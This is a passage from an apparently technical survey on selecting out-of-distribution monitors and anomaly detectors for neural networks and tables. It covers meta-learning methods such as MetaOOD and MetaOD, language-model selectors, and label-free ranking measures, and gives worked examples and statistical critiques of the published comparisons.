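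The time saved depends on whether early results predict later ones. With 500 OOD images and a detection rate of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is ±3.5 percentage points, so the first round can remove clearly bad settings but may also drop one that is slightly better than the rest. Testing all settings on the same images reduces this risk. Early stopping saves little for monitors like the box monitor if most of the time goes into clustering the training activations, because the clustering has to finish before the monitor can score any images.

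No search method can make up for a tuning set that is too small. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true detection rate of 17%, and the program tests each on 100 OOD images. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring candidate will appear to detect about 27%. A separate test set would correct the reported figure, but the program would still have chosen among the candidates by chance.

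## Predicting the best monitor from results on other datasets

Choosing a monitor by trial requires anomalies to test the candidates on. Meta-learning instead uses monitors' results on earlier datasets, for which researchers had labelled the anomalies, to predict which monitor will do best on a new one. The user doesn't have to run any candidates on the new dataset.

The past results form a performance matrix, with a row for each dataset and a column for each monitor. In this invented example, two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the images in each dataset, and the last three columns give the AUROC in per cent:

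| Past dataset | Brightness | Edge density | Energy | k-nearest-neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 0.6 | 0.8 | 82 | 86 | 93 |
| Apple leaves | 0.4 | 0.3 | 79 | 88 | 70 |
| Birds | 0.9 | 0.3 | 90 | 87 | 75 |
| Average | | | 83.7 | 87.0 | 79.3 |

Suppose the new dataset contains Nevada signs, with a brightness of 0.7 and an edge density of 0.7. A global-best rule picks the monitor with the highest average, k-nearest-neighbour, regardless of these values. A nearest-dataset rule picks the monitor that did best on the dataset most similar in these two values. The Nevada signs are 0.14 from the German signs, 0.45 from the birds and 0.50 from the leaves, so this rule picks Mahalanobis, which did best on the German signs.

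If monitors perform on Nevada signs as they did on German ones, the nearest-dataset rule gains 7 points over the global-best rule. If the two sets of signs are only superficially similar and the results look more like those on leaves, the nearest-dataset rule loses 18 points. The global-best rule is safer here because it picks k-nearest-neighbour, which is never more than 7 points behind the best monitor.

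### MetaOD and the cost of unfamiliar datasets

*Automating Outlier Detection via Meta-Learning* (Zhao, Rossi and Akoglu, 2020) develops this idea for outlier detection, the related task of finding unusual rows in an unlabelled table. Each of the 302 columns in the performance matrix of its program, MetaOD, represents one of eight detection algorithms with particular settings, so choosing a column selects both the algorithm and its settings.

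MetaOD describes each dataset by statistics such as variance and skewness, and by the output of four fast detectors, for example the largest gap between neighbouring outlier scores. It then approximates the performance P_ij of candidate j on dataset i by a product of two short vectors:

P_ij ≈ uᵢ · vⱼ

The vector uᵢ represents the dataset, and vⱼ represents the candidate. A new dataset has no results from which to compute u, so a random forest predicts u from the dataset's description. If it predicts (0.8, 0.3), a candidate with v = (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78, and one with v = (0.7, 1.0) scores 0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86, so MetaOD would choose the second.

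Because only the top choice matters, MetaOD fits the vectors to get the ranking right instead of the individual values. For each dataset it maximises the discounted cumulative gain,

DCGᵢ = Σⱼ (2^P_ij − 1) / log₂(1 + r_ij)

where r_ij is the candidate's predicted rank. With two candidates whose true performances are 0.9 and 0.5, the correct order gives 1.13 and the wrong order 0.96. MetaOD replaces the rank with a smooth approximation so that it can use gradient descent.

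Zhao and colleagues tested MetaOD on two collections. The first had 100 datasets in 20 families of five, so a new dataset always had four close relatives among the past ones. MetaOD's average precision, which is high when the top-scoring rows are mostly real outliers, was about 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the nearest-dataset rule and 0.15 for the global-best rule. The second collection had 62 unrelated datasets, and on these the global-best rule beat the nearest-dataset rule. MetaOD was not significantly better (p = 0.11) than always using isolation forest, a popular detector that separates points by random splits. MetaOD's choices were statistically comparable to the 4th best of the 302 candidates in the first collection and the 58th best in the second.

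*Toward Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (2022) defines similarity differently. Its method, ELECT, treats two datasets as similar if detectors perform similarly on both. Since a new dataset has no labels, ELECT trains a few candidate detectors on it and estimates their performance from quality measures that don't need labels. It significantly outperformed MetaOD in a controlled test (p = 0.0016), but it loses the advantage of choosing a detector without running any candidates.

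### How MetaOOD chooses a monitor

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MetaOOD*, applied meta-learning to monitors for neural networks. Each row of their matrix is a pair of datasets, one ID and one OOD, and each column is one of 11 monitors. The method works as follows:

1. Run all monitors on the past pairs and record the AUROC.
2. Write a short description of every dataset and monitor. The one for CIFAR-10 lists its ten classes and gives the image size. The ones for monitors come from the documentation of PyTorch-OOD.
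3. Turn each description into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, with a language model trained to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors.
4. Join the embeddings of the ID dataset, the OOD dataset and the monitor, and train a predictor f to estimate the monitor's performance from them. The predictor is XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.
5. For a new pair, compute a prediction for every monitor and choose the highest.

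The last step is

j* = argmaxⱼ f(e_ID, e_OOD, eⱼ)

where e_ID and e_OOD are the embeddings of the two datasets and eⱼ that of monitor j. The whole selection takes seconds, because the program reads two short texts instead of processing images.

Qin and colleagues also built a variant that uses measurements of the images (colour, edges, texture) and statistics of the network's softmax outputs. It did worse than the text version, and combining the two gave about the same result as text alone. Replacing XGBoost with a small neural network made the choices less stable, which is unsurprising with so little data. The training split they describe in detail has CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and six OOD datasets, which makes 6 × 11 = 66 training examples with 2,304 input numbers each.

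### The margin over a fixed choice

The test compared MetaOOD with 11 other ways of choosing a monitor on 24 dataset pairs. Four of these involve no learning: always using the softmax score, always using ODIN, averaging the scores of all monitors, and choosing at random. Six learn from past results. They are the global-best rule, the nearest-dataset rule, ISAC, which groups similar datasets, ALORS, which factorises the performance matrix, NCF, which extends this idea, and the image-based variant of MetaOOD. The eleventh uses GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, to pick a monitor from the same descriptions that MetaOOD uses. MetaOOD had the best average rank, and GPT-4o mini was among the top three.

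Average ranks can make small differences look large. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and SSB-hard as OOD data, the Openmax monitor ranks fifth of 11, but its AUROC is only 0.3 points below the best. Openmax measures how far an input's logits are from the centre of each class and uses the most extreme training distances to estimate how unusual those distances are. Openmax matters here because GPT-4o mini chose it for every pair, and a global-best rule would also choose it on the six training pairs with CIFAR-10, where it has the highest average AUROC.

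The published AUROC values show how much a selector could gain over such a fixed choice. The table covers the 15 test pairs that Qin and colleagues list explicitly, five for each ID dataset. Each number is the average gap to the best of the 11 monitors, in points:

| ID dataset | Always Openmax | Always softmax score | Always Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet | 0.9 | 4.6 | 19.9 |
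| FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) | 7.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even a perfect selector would improve on Openmax by less than one point on average. Nearly all the possible improvement is on FashionMNIST, where the Mahalanobis monitor exceeds 99% on all five OOD datasets and Openmax stays between 90.8% and 94.1%. Avoiding a bad monitor matters more than finding the best one. For example, on ImageNet with iNaturalist photographs, Mahalanobis scores 61.2% and Openmax scores 93.7%.

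Qin and colleagues compared MetaOOD with each alternative by a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences in AUROC across pairs tend to favour one side. They conclude that MetaOOD is significantly better than all 11:

| Compared with | p-value | Below 0.05/11 ≈ 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, ODIN, average of all monitors | < 0.0001 each | yes |
| ISAC | 0.0001 | yes |
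| Nearest-dataset rule | 0.0004 | yes |
| Random choice | 0.0005 | yes |
| NCF | 0.0027 | yes |
| Global-best rule | 0.018 | no |
| ALORS | 0.018 | no |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.018 | no |
| Image-based variant of MetaOOD | 0.0357 | no |

When many tests are run, some will be significant by chance, so the last column applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Seven of the eleven results remain significant. The other four are the comparisons with the strongest rivals, and they would not be significant under the milder Holm correction either.

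The joint claim that MetaOOD beats all 11 alternatives doesn't need the correction, because it only requires each test to pass at 0.05, and all of them do. The correction is needed when someone picks out individual comparisons to rely on, such as the one with the global-best rule.

A more serious problem is that the test assumes the 24 pairs are independent, but they come from at most four ID datasets. In the table's data, Openmax loses to Mahalanobis five times on FashionMNIST, but these losses may have the same cause, and a sixth OOD dataset would add little evidence. The three p-values of 0.018 are probably not three separate results either. If the global-best rule and ALORS also chose Openmax every time, as GPT-4o mini did, all three comparisons are the same.

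The test pairs also shared datasets with the training pairs, although Qin and colleagues write that no dataset in a test pair had occurred in training. The textures dataset is in both the training and test OOD data, under the names "Texture" and "Textures". CIFAR-100 is an OOD dataset in training and an ID dataset in the test pairs.

It is unclear which ID datasets other than CIFAR-10 the predictor was trained on. The training data for the published analysis of its decision trees must have included some, because the trees split on the ID embedding about as often as on the OOD embedding. If CIFAR-10 had been the only ID dataset, its embedding would have been the same in every training example, so the trees could not have split on it, and the predictor would have ranked the monitors the same way for clothing as for ImageNet. The other ID datasets may have come from the "similar" splits that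 the paper mentions but does not list. Knowing which ones were used would help to judge whether MetaOOD can handle an unfamiliar ID dataset.

### Information missing from the descriptions

MetaOOD needs a description of the OOD dataset, so in practice a user has to describe the anomalies in advance. The maker of a traffic-sign classifier can write "road signs from other countries" or "advertising billboards", but can't describe anomalies that nobody expects. Qin and colleagues found that rewording the descriptions made no significant difference, but they kept the meaning the same, so this doesn't show what happens if a user describes the wrong anomalies. A user could write ten plausible descriptions, predict each monitor's AUROC for each description, and choose the monitor with the highest average or worst-case AUROC.

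The descriptions also contain nothing about the network, so two networks trained on CIFAR-10 get the same recommendation, whatever their architecture or training recipe. If training with MixUp made energy a poor choice, as it did for Szyc and colleagues, MetaOOD's recommendation would not change. The image-based variant's recommendation might, since its inputs include statistics of the network's softmax outputs. The experiment could have measured this advantage only if the test included several networks per dataset.

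MetaOOD chooses a monitor but not its settings. Its matrix has only one column for ODIN, and the results in it are poor. Averaged over CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as OOD data, ODIN scores 64.6% on the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 82.87% for the tuned ODIN of Zhang and colleagues. Differences between the networks may explain part of the gap, but a predictor trained on the lower results would learn never to choose ODIN. MetaOD's solution, a separate column for each setting, would work here too. Ten settings for each of the 11 monitors would make 110 columns and require ten times as many runs on the past datasets, but those runs happen only once and every later user benefits.

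Finally, the program always names a monitor, even if no past dataset resembles the new one. Qin and colleagues want to add an "I do not know" answer. A simple version would measure the distance to the nearest past dataset and fall back on the global-best monitor if that distance is too large. MetaOD's results support this, because the nearest-dataset rule won on related datasets and lost on unrelated ones. The developer would need to tune the distance limit, but can do so by leaving out past datasets one at a time.

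A more cautious approach is to use the predictor to make a shortlist. A program could take the three monitors with the highest predicted performance, add the global-best one, and test only those on held-out classes or other stand-ins for out-of-distribution data. A wrong prediction would then waste some computing time rather than leave the user with a bad monitor.

### Video and other combined inputs

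*M3OOD* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to networks that recognise actions from video frames and optical flow, which records how each part of the image moves. It uses a pre-trained network to compute embeddings from video rather than from text, and adds handcrafted features such as colourfulness and the amount of motion. The method chooses among nine candidate monitors, and the paper compares it with ten other selectors on 12 test cases.

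Some monitors' scores varied more across datasets than others'. When the held-out classes of one dataset served as OOD data, Mahalanobis scored 97.14% on UCF101 but 35.83% on Kinetics-600, far worse than guessing. ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how far the features lie outside the main directions of the training data, was much steadier. Over the 12 published cases, always choosing ViM would have scored only 1.4 points below the best monitor on average and 5.8 points below it at worst. Someone can identify ViM as the right fixed choice only after seeing these results, so comparing a selector with it favors ViM.

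M3OOD had the best average rank, but its advantage was not significant over the nearest-dataset rule (p = 0.0625) or ALORS (p = 0.125). The comparison with the global-best rule gave p = 0.0312, which would not survive a correction for ten tests. These values say more about the size of the experiment than about the method. In an exact Wilcoxon test, cases where both selectors do equally well drop out, and if all n remaining cases favour the same side, the p-value is

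p = 2 / 2ⁿ

This gives 0.125 for n = 4, 0.0625 for n = 5 and 0.0312 for n = 6, which match the published values. M3OOD probably tied with the nearest-dataset rule in seven of the 12 cases and did better in the other five. With only five untied cases, the test cannot give a p-value below 0.05, however large the differences are.

Qin and colleagues also report a large saving in time. On HMDB51, computing the embeddings took 1,577 seconds (about 26 minutes) and choosing a monitor took 1.6 seconds, while fine-tuning the network took about 80 minutes. But the user has to train the network anyway, so the fair comparison is with the time it takes to run nine monitors on the trained network. That could well be less than the time needed to compute the embeddings.

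M3OOD still has no "I do not know" answer and, like MetaOOD, doesn't choose settings.

### Copying a tuned pipeline from the most similar dataset

In *Automated Machine Learning for Unsupervised Tabular Tasks*, Singh, Gijsbers and colleagues (2025) first use the labels of each past dataset to search for the best detector and settings for it. For a new table, their method, LOTUS, finds the most similar past dataset and reuses its detector and settings.

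The difficulty is that two tables may have different columns, such as blood values in one and engine temperatures in the other. LOTUS therefore ignores what the columns mean and compares the distances between rows within each table. Let A_ii′ be the distance between rows i and i′ of the first table and B_jj′ the distance between rows j and j′ of the second. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance looks for the matching P between rows that preserves these distances best:

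GW = min over P of Σ (A_ii′ − B_jj′)² · P_ij · P_i′j′

Here P_ij is the share of the total weight that links row i to row j. For example, a table with one column and the rows 0, 1 and 2 is at distance zero from a table with two columns and the rows (5, 0), (5, 1) and (5, 2), because matching the rows in order preserves every distance between rows. Computing the exact value is too slow for large tables, so LOTUS uses an approximation whose running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. Before computing it, LOTUS transforms the columns into independent components to reduce the influence of scale and redundant columns.

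Singh and colleagues tested LOTUS on 46 tables, treating each in turn as the new dataset and the others as past datasets. They estimate a 74% probability that LOTUS beats MetaOD on a new dataset by more than one percentage point of AUROC, a 24% probability that the two are practically equal, and a 2% probability that MetaOD is better. When they compared average ranks on the 43 tables that MetaOD could process, LOTUS came first but was not significantly ahead of MetaOD or isolation forest. LOTUS also fails if no past dataset is similar to the new one, which happened in one of their clustering experiments.

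LOTUS works on tables, and Singh and colleagues did not test it on neural networks. But a layer's activations also form a table, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and LOTUS's distance doesn't require the layers being compared to have the same number of neurons. Comparing networks this way would take into account the training recipe, which MetaOOD's descriptions leave out. The monitors' settings would have to be in a form that transfers between networks, such as a clipping percentile for ReAct instead of a fixed level. The comparison would still contain no information about the anomalies, since only ID data is available for a new network.

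### Language models as selectors

Asking a language model for a recommendation is the simplest approach, because the user needs no performance matrix. The MetaOOD experiment gave GPT-4o mini descriptions of the datasets and monitors and asked it to name the monitor with the highest AUROC for each pair of datasets. Qin and colleagues consider the model a reasonable selector that works without prior knowledge of the monitors' results. Both claims are doubtful. Many papers with results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are available online, so the model's training data may well have included some of them. The model also gave the same answer 24 times, so it was recommending a good default rather than selecting a monitor for each pair.

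GPT-4o mini did poorly in the M3OOD experiment (p = 0.0015 in favour of M3OOD), where Openmax was not a candidate. This fits the idea that GPT-4o mini did well earlier because it favoured Openmax, which happened to perform well. It may also have done poorly because video is a less familiar subject than standard image datasets. Neither experiment included newer and larger models, which might do better.

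Chen, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *PyOD 2*, gave the language model a more structured task. PyOD 2 is a software library for outlier detection, and its selector works in three steps. First it extracts strengths and weaknesses of each detector from papers and code, such as "effective in high-dimensional data". Then it computes statistics of the user's dataset, which a language model turns into tags like "noisy features". Finally it scores each detector m against the tags T,

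S(m, T) = similarity(strengths of m, T) − penalty(weaknesses of m, T)

and the language model picks one of the detectors that score above a limit, with a written explanation.

On 17 datasets with ten candidate detectors, the selector's average rank among five approaches was 2.41. Always using an autoencoder, a network that flags inputs it can't reconstruct well, had an average rank of 2.65. Over all 17 datasets, the ranks total 41 and 45, so the selector's whole advantage is four places. Adding notes about the data made the selector's total one place worse. Chen and colleagues report no significance test and did not compare the selector with a global-best rule. Among the simple baselines that ignore the new dataset, that rule was the hardest for MetaOOD and M3OOD to beat.

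Agents, which are language models that can write and run code, automate the whole job. *Integrating Anomaly Detection into Agentic AI for Proactive Risk Management* (2026) describes one such system, AD-AGENT, which interprets the user's request, selects a detector, looks up documentation, writes and debugs the code, evaluates the result and tunes the settings. The paper proposes a fall-prevention system based on this workflow. In *AutoIAD* (2025), a manager agent splits the work of building an industrial anomaly detector among specialised agents and checks their output, such as whether the data-loading code works. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026) continues this work on industrial data. Working code helps users without expertise, but checking that it runs doesn't show that the agent picked the right detector.

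An agent can also write a new detector instead of choosing one. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026), a language model starts from a simple program for time series and edits it repeatedly, and a fixed test procedure evaluates each version. According to the paper, the resulting detectors are short, readable and competitive with the best existing ones, and the user needs little knowledge of the field. For a monitor for a neural network, the user would have to supply the test procedure, including the examples of anomalies that meta-learning was supposed to make unnecessary. The risk of overfitting to those examples would also be greater than in an ordinary search, because an agent can change far more by rewriting the whole program than by adjusting seven parameters.

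## Ranking monitors without any labelled anomalies

Meta-learning methods such as MetaOD still need labelled anomalies from earlier datasets, but other methods need no labels. They run every candidate on the same unlabelled data, which probably contain a few anomalies, and rank the candidates by a number computed from their scores. Stand-alone measures rate each candidate by itself, while consensus measures rate it by how well it agrees with the others. Researchers have mostly tested these measures on detectors trained directly on tables, time series or graphs, not on monitors of an existing network.

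### Stand-alone measures

IREOS assumes that a real anomaly is easy to separate from all other data. For each input j, a program trains a small classifier to tell that one input from the rest and records how well this works as a number pⱼ. According to Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *The Need for Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, the rating of candidate i is then a weighted average,

IREOSᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ wᵢⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

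where the weight wᵢⱼ comes from the candidate's score for input j and is close to zero for inputs that look normal. The full version averages this over several settings of the classifier. Suppose a billboard has p = 0.9 and two traffic signs have 0.2 and 0.1. A candidate that gives them weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gets a rating of 0.75. One that puts the weight of 0.8 on the first sign and 0.1 on the other two inputs gets 0.26. Several nearly identical billboards would break the assumption, because each is hard to separate from the others. IREOS can correct for this if the user specifies how large such groups may be.

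The Mass-Volume measure assumes that normal data fill a small part of the input space. It is the volume of the region that a candidate monitor must accept to include a given share of the data, such as 95%, and a smaller volume is better. The closely related Excess-Mass measure subtracts a multiple of a region's volume from the share of data inside it.

Other measures use only the gap between high and low scores. The Xie-Beni index splits the scores sⱼ into a high group O and a low group I, with means c_O and c_I:

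XB = [Σ_{j in O} (sⱼ − c_O)² + Σ_{j in I} (sⱼ − c_I)²] / [n · (c_O − c_I)²]

Here n is the number of inputs. A low index means that the scores form two tight groups that are far apart. For the scores 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, with 5 and 6 in the high group, the index is 2.5/(5 · 3.5²) = 0.041. Squaring all five scores lowers the index to 0.028, although the ranking of the inputs, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same. Ma and colleagues note the more basic problem that a detector that outputs 0 or 1 at random would also get a low index.

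Li, Wang and van Leeuwen (2025), in *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, use a similar measure to tune detectors that look for unusual nodes in a graph, such as fraudulent accounts in a network of customers. Settings matter a lot for these detectors. Across ten algorithms, the AUROC of the worst setting was on average between 7.3% and 30.0% below that of the best, depending on the algorithm. Many published results come from settings that researchers chose with the help of test labels, so they overstate what a user could expect. Li and colleagues instead choose the setting with the largest margin

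T = (μ_O − μ_I) / √(σ_O² + σ_I²)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores in each group, and O contains the k highest scores.

They argue that maximising the margin minimises missed anomalies and false alarms together. But their proof assumes that O contains the true anomalies, while the program has to fill O with the inputs that the candidate scores highest. The mean of the k highest scores can never be lower than the mean of the rest, so the margin stays positive even if the candidate ranks every anomaly as normal. Li and colleagues report that the measure works for choosing settings but warn against using it to compare different algorithms. A program could therefore use it to choose the number of neighbours for a k-nearest-neighbour monitor, but not to choose between that monitor and an energy-based one.

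### Consensus measures

Consensus measures assume that good candidates are close to the truth and therefore close to each other, whereas bad candidates make different mistakes. The simplest one, ModelCentrality, is a candidate's average similarity to the other N − 1 candidates:

MCᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) · Σ_{m ≠ i} B_im

B_im measures how similarly candidates i and m rank the inputs, for instance by the share of pairs they put in the same order. UDR compares a candidate only with the same algorithm under other settings and takes the median similarity. It assumes that a good algorithm gives stable results whatever its settings. This is doubtful for outlier detectors, because many are sensitive to their settings.

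Two other measures work in rounds. HITS, developed to rank web pages, alternates between rating inputs and rating candidates. An input's rating rises if highly rated candidates score it as unusual, and a candidate's rating rises if it scores highly rated inputs as unusual. The ensemble method averages all the candidates' rankings and builds a group of the candidates whose rankings are closest to that average. It then rates every candidate by how similar its ranking is to the group's average.

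All of these measures can fail if most candidates share an error. Suppose a program has four images: ordinary signs A and B, a sign G in bright glare, and a billboard E in the shade. Only the billboard is OOD. The first three candidates are k-nearest-neighbour monitors with different values of k. All three read an early layer that responds mainly to brightness. The fourth candidate is the energy monitor. The last column gives the share of the six image pairs that a candidate orders the same way as another candidate, averaged over the other three.

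| Candidate | Ranking, most unusual first | AUROC (%) | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5 | G, A, B, E | 0 | 0.72 |
| k = 10 | A, G, B, E | 0 | 0.61 |
| k = 20 | G, B, A, E | 0 | 0.61 |
| Energy | E, G, A, B | 100 | 0.39 |

ModelCentrality picks k = 5, which ranks the billboard as the most normal image. It ranks the only correct monitor last. If the program added three more versions of the energy monitor with the same ranking, energy would win by 0.69 to 0.61. The result depends on how many variants of each monitor someone includes. A program could reduce this problem by first merging near-identical candidates into a single vote.

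### A test with 297 detectors

Ma and colleagues ran the largest comparison of these measures. They trained eight detection algorithms with various settings, 297 candidates in all, on 39 tables, and used each measure to choose one candidate per table. They compared the choices with two baselines. The first was the average performance of all 297 candidates, which is what a random choice would achieve on average. The second was the average performance of isolation forest over 81 settings, which is what a user would get on average by choosing its settings at random, although the paper describes this baseline as using default settings.

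The table shows the average precision of the chosen detectors and the p-values of one-sided tests. The versions of UDR and ModelCentrality shown here compare rankings with a similarity measure that gives most weight to the top of each ranking.

| Selection by | Mean average precision | p, better than random | p, better than isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie-Beni index | 0.354 | 0.500 | 0.981 |
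| Excess-Mass | 0.322 | 0.539 | 0.979 |
| IREOS | 0.335 | 0.303 | 0.908 |
| UDR | 0.384 | 0.004 | 0.825 |
| ModelCentrality | 0.404 | < 0.001 | 0.182 |
| HITS | 0.397 | < 0.001 | 0.494 |
| Ensemble | 0.371 | 0.002 | 0.730 |
| Random choice | 0.342 | – | – |
| Isolation forest | 0.399 | < 0.001 | – |

None of the stand-alone measures beat a random choice, not even the Xie-Beni index, which Ma and colleagues supplied with the true number of outliers in each table. All the consensus measures beat a random choice, but none beat isolation forest. Ma and colleagues conclude that none of the measures is useful in practice, because using them means training 297 detectors to do no better than a single fast one.

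The results are slightly better by AUROC. IREOS beat a random choice (p = 0.006), with a mean AUROC of 73.0% against 70.4%. ModelCentrality beat isolation forest by less than one point, with p-values between 0.011 and 0.036 depending on the similarity measure. These p-values would not remain significant after correcting for the number of measures tested. IREOS is very slow because it trains a classifier for every row. It took more than 16 days on the largest table (49,534 rows), while HITS finished within ten minutes.

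Consensus may have matched isolation forest partly because isolation forest supplied 81 of the 297 candidates, more than any other algorithm, and was also the best algorithm on average. The same measures might have done worse in a pool dominated by a weak algorithm. The p-values also depend on the tables being independent, but several come from the same source. A table named Pima appears twice with the same number of rows, columns and outliers.

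A better method could still have improved results considerably. Another algorithm beat isolation forest on 28 of the 39 tables, and isolation forest was statistically comparable only to the 84th best candidate. Even a weak label-free measure may help as one input to a larger method such as ELECT. Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, also judge that existing selection methods bring little benefit. They suggest comparing detectors within groups of applications that share the type of data, the type of anomaly and the time limits, so that results on one dataset better predict results on the next.

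### Surrogate measures for time series

Goswami, Challu and colleagues (2022) had more success with signals such as heartbeats, breathing and server loads in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection*. They trained 19 candidate monitors, using five methods with three or four settings each, and used ten datasets to test 17 measures of three kinds for ranking them.

The first kind is prediction error. Many of the detectors forecast or reconstruct the signal, and a candidate that does this accurately should also notice when something unusual happens. For a signal x with predictions x̂ at T points in time, one such measure is the mean squared error,

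MSE = (1/T) · Σₜ (xₜ − x̂ₜ)²

Its weakness is that a good detector should predict anomalies badly, and without labels nobody can leave the anomalies out of the average.

The second kind inserts artificial anomalies into the signal and checks which candidate finds them. Goswami and colleagues used nine types, including added noise, a stretch that speeds up or slows down, and a "cutoff" that replaces part of the signal with noise around a fixed level. This method assumes that real anomalies resemble the artificial ones. Tuning an image monitor on stand-in OOD data makes the same assumption. The third kind is consensus, which they measured by a candidate's average distance to its one, three or five nearest neighbours among the other candidates.

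The table shows the number of datasets, out of ten, on which each method of choosing a detector did significantly better or worse than choosing at random. Goswami and colleagues scored the chosen detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies detected.

| Selection by | Better than random | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared prediction error | 3 | 4 |
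| Artificial anomalies, cutoff | 8 | 0 |
| Artificial anomalies, changed scale | 8 | 0 |
| Artificial anomalies, noise | 5 | 0 |
| Consensus, nearest neighbour | 0 | 7 |
| Consensus, five nearest neighbours | 3 | 3 |
| Five artificial-anomaly measures, merged | 4 | 0 |
| Minimum-influence measure | 7 | 0 |
| Labels for a fifth of the data | 4 | 0 |

Consensus did much worse here than in the study by Ma and colleagues. Goswami and colleagues suspect that bad candidates produced similar rankings. The choice of neighbours probably made this worse. A candidate's nearest neighbour is often the same method with another setting, so a candidate can score well just because its method produces similar rankings under different settings. Each candidate has at most three neighbours of this kind, so a comparison with five neighbours must include another method. Results did improve when five were used.

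Goswami and colleagues merged the rankings from different measures with the Borda method. With N candidates, a candidate gets N − r points from each measure that ranks it in place r, and the merged ranking orders the candidates by total points. Suppose three measures rank candidates A, B and C as ABC, ACB and CBA. A gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so the merged ranking is ACB. The three original rankings order 1, 0 and 2 pairs differently from the merged one, an average of 1.

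To find unreliable measures, the program leaves out one at a time and merges the rest. Without CBA the average disagreement falls to 0.5, so the program treats CBA as unreliable. Without ACB it rises to 1.5, so ACB fits the others best. The minimum-influence measure in the table is the best-fitting one, and the program uses it alone. The test assumes that most measures are good. If most shared an error, it would discard the correct one, just as consensus between detectors would.

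The minimum-influence measure was never significantly worse than choosing with labels and was better on one dataset. But choosing with labels is a weak baseline, since it beat a random choice on only four of the ten datasets. Nine of the ten come from a collection of 250 signals with one anomaly each, so a fifth of such a dataset contains only about six labelled anomalies on average.

The choice of the five merged measures also depended partly on labels, because Goswami and colleagues picked the ones that had done best on the same ten datasets. They argue that the same five would suit new data, but a stricter test would be to pick the measures using nine datasets and try them on the tenth. Knowledge of the application can also guide the choice of artificial anomalies. For example, changes of speed worked well on breathing signals, where slow breathing can be a sign of sleep apnoea.

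### Machine sounds that nobody has tuned for

In DCASE Task 2, an annual competition, participants build detectors that recognise faulty machines by their sound. Under its "first-shot" rules, participants cannot tune their detectors to each machine, because the machine types in the final test differ from those with labelled anomalies in the development data. For each new type, they get 990 normal recordings from one set of conditions (the source) and only 10 from another (the target), and a single threshold has to work for both.

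Mkrtchian (2026), in *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection*, scores the recordings by nearest-neighbour distance in the features of an existing audio network, which stays unchanged. The candidates differ mainly in how they adjust the scores for the two conditions. To rank them, a program holds out half of the normal recordings from each condition, fits the candidate on the rest and compares the scores of the two held-out halves:

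C = (1/S) · Σᵣ KS(source scores in split r, target scores in split r)

S is the number of random splits, here ten. KS is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest difference, across all scores, between the shares of the two groups that fall below the same score. If 80% of source recordings but only 30% of target recordings score below some value, KS is at least 0.5, and a threshold at that value would cause false alarms on 20% of source recordings and 70% of target recordings. The program picks the candidate with the lowest C. This choice relies on the assumption that a candidate with similar false alarm rates in both conditions will also detect faults well.

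On the 2025 data, C's ranking of 45 candidates had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the official test score, compared with 0.06 for the score on the labelled development machines. Choosing by C instead of the development score raised the test score from 55.83 to 59.34. Adding six more candidates raised it to 61.05, which would have placed fourth among 35 teams.

The result did not replicate in other years. The table lists the official scores for the same 51 candidates in three competitions. The fixed default replaces each score with its approximate percentile among normal recordings from the same condition.

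| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of C with the test score | 0.54 | −0.10 | 0.81 |
| Chosen by development score | 62.23 | 57.64 | 55.83 |
| Chosen by C alone | 47.60 | 47.48 | 61.05 |
| Chosen by C after a veto | 63.52 | 56.29 | 61.05 |
| Fixed default | 63.68 | 57.69 | 59.34 |
| Best of the 51 | 64.14 | 60.11 | 61.05 |

In 2023 and 2024, selecting by C alone gave a candidate whose scores were well balanced but barely separated faulty machines from normal ones. Mkrtchian therefore added a veto that removes the worst tenth of candidates by development score. The veto needs labelled anomalies, though these come from other machines, and he introduced it only after seeing such a failure. After he accounts for the similarity between many of the candidates, only the 2025 correlation is statistically convincing. He recommends the fixed default when nothing is known about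 the coming year.

C is also imprecise, because each split leaves only five target recordings to compare. Even if both groups had the same distribution, KS would average about 0.36. Mkrtchian also cites a failed attempt by Zhou and Wang (2026) to select sound detectors by "pseudo-validation", but he doesn't describe it further. In July 2026 he published his choice for that year's competition before the organisers had released the answers for individual recordings, so it can be tested without the influence of hindsight.

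### From raw data to an existing network

Ma and colleagues trained their detectors on raw tables, Goswami and colleagues on raw signals, and Li and colleagues on the graphs themselves. Only Mkrtchian's candidates used features from an already trained network, and they were meant to find faulty machines, not inputs on which the network would give a wrong answer. None of the four studies shows how well these measures rank monitors of a classifier.

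The outlier tables contain known anomalies, whereas the developer of a traffic-sign classifier may have only ordinary signs before deployment. Consensus on such data reflects only how similarly the monitors rank normal inputs. Inputs recorded on the road would help, but anomalies may be too rare among them. With 10 anomalies among 1,000 inputs, only 9,900 of the 499,500 pairs, or 2%, contain one anomaly and one normal input. Two monitors can therefore agree on 98% of pairs even if one has an AUROC of 100% and the other 0%. Similarity measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking reduce this problem.

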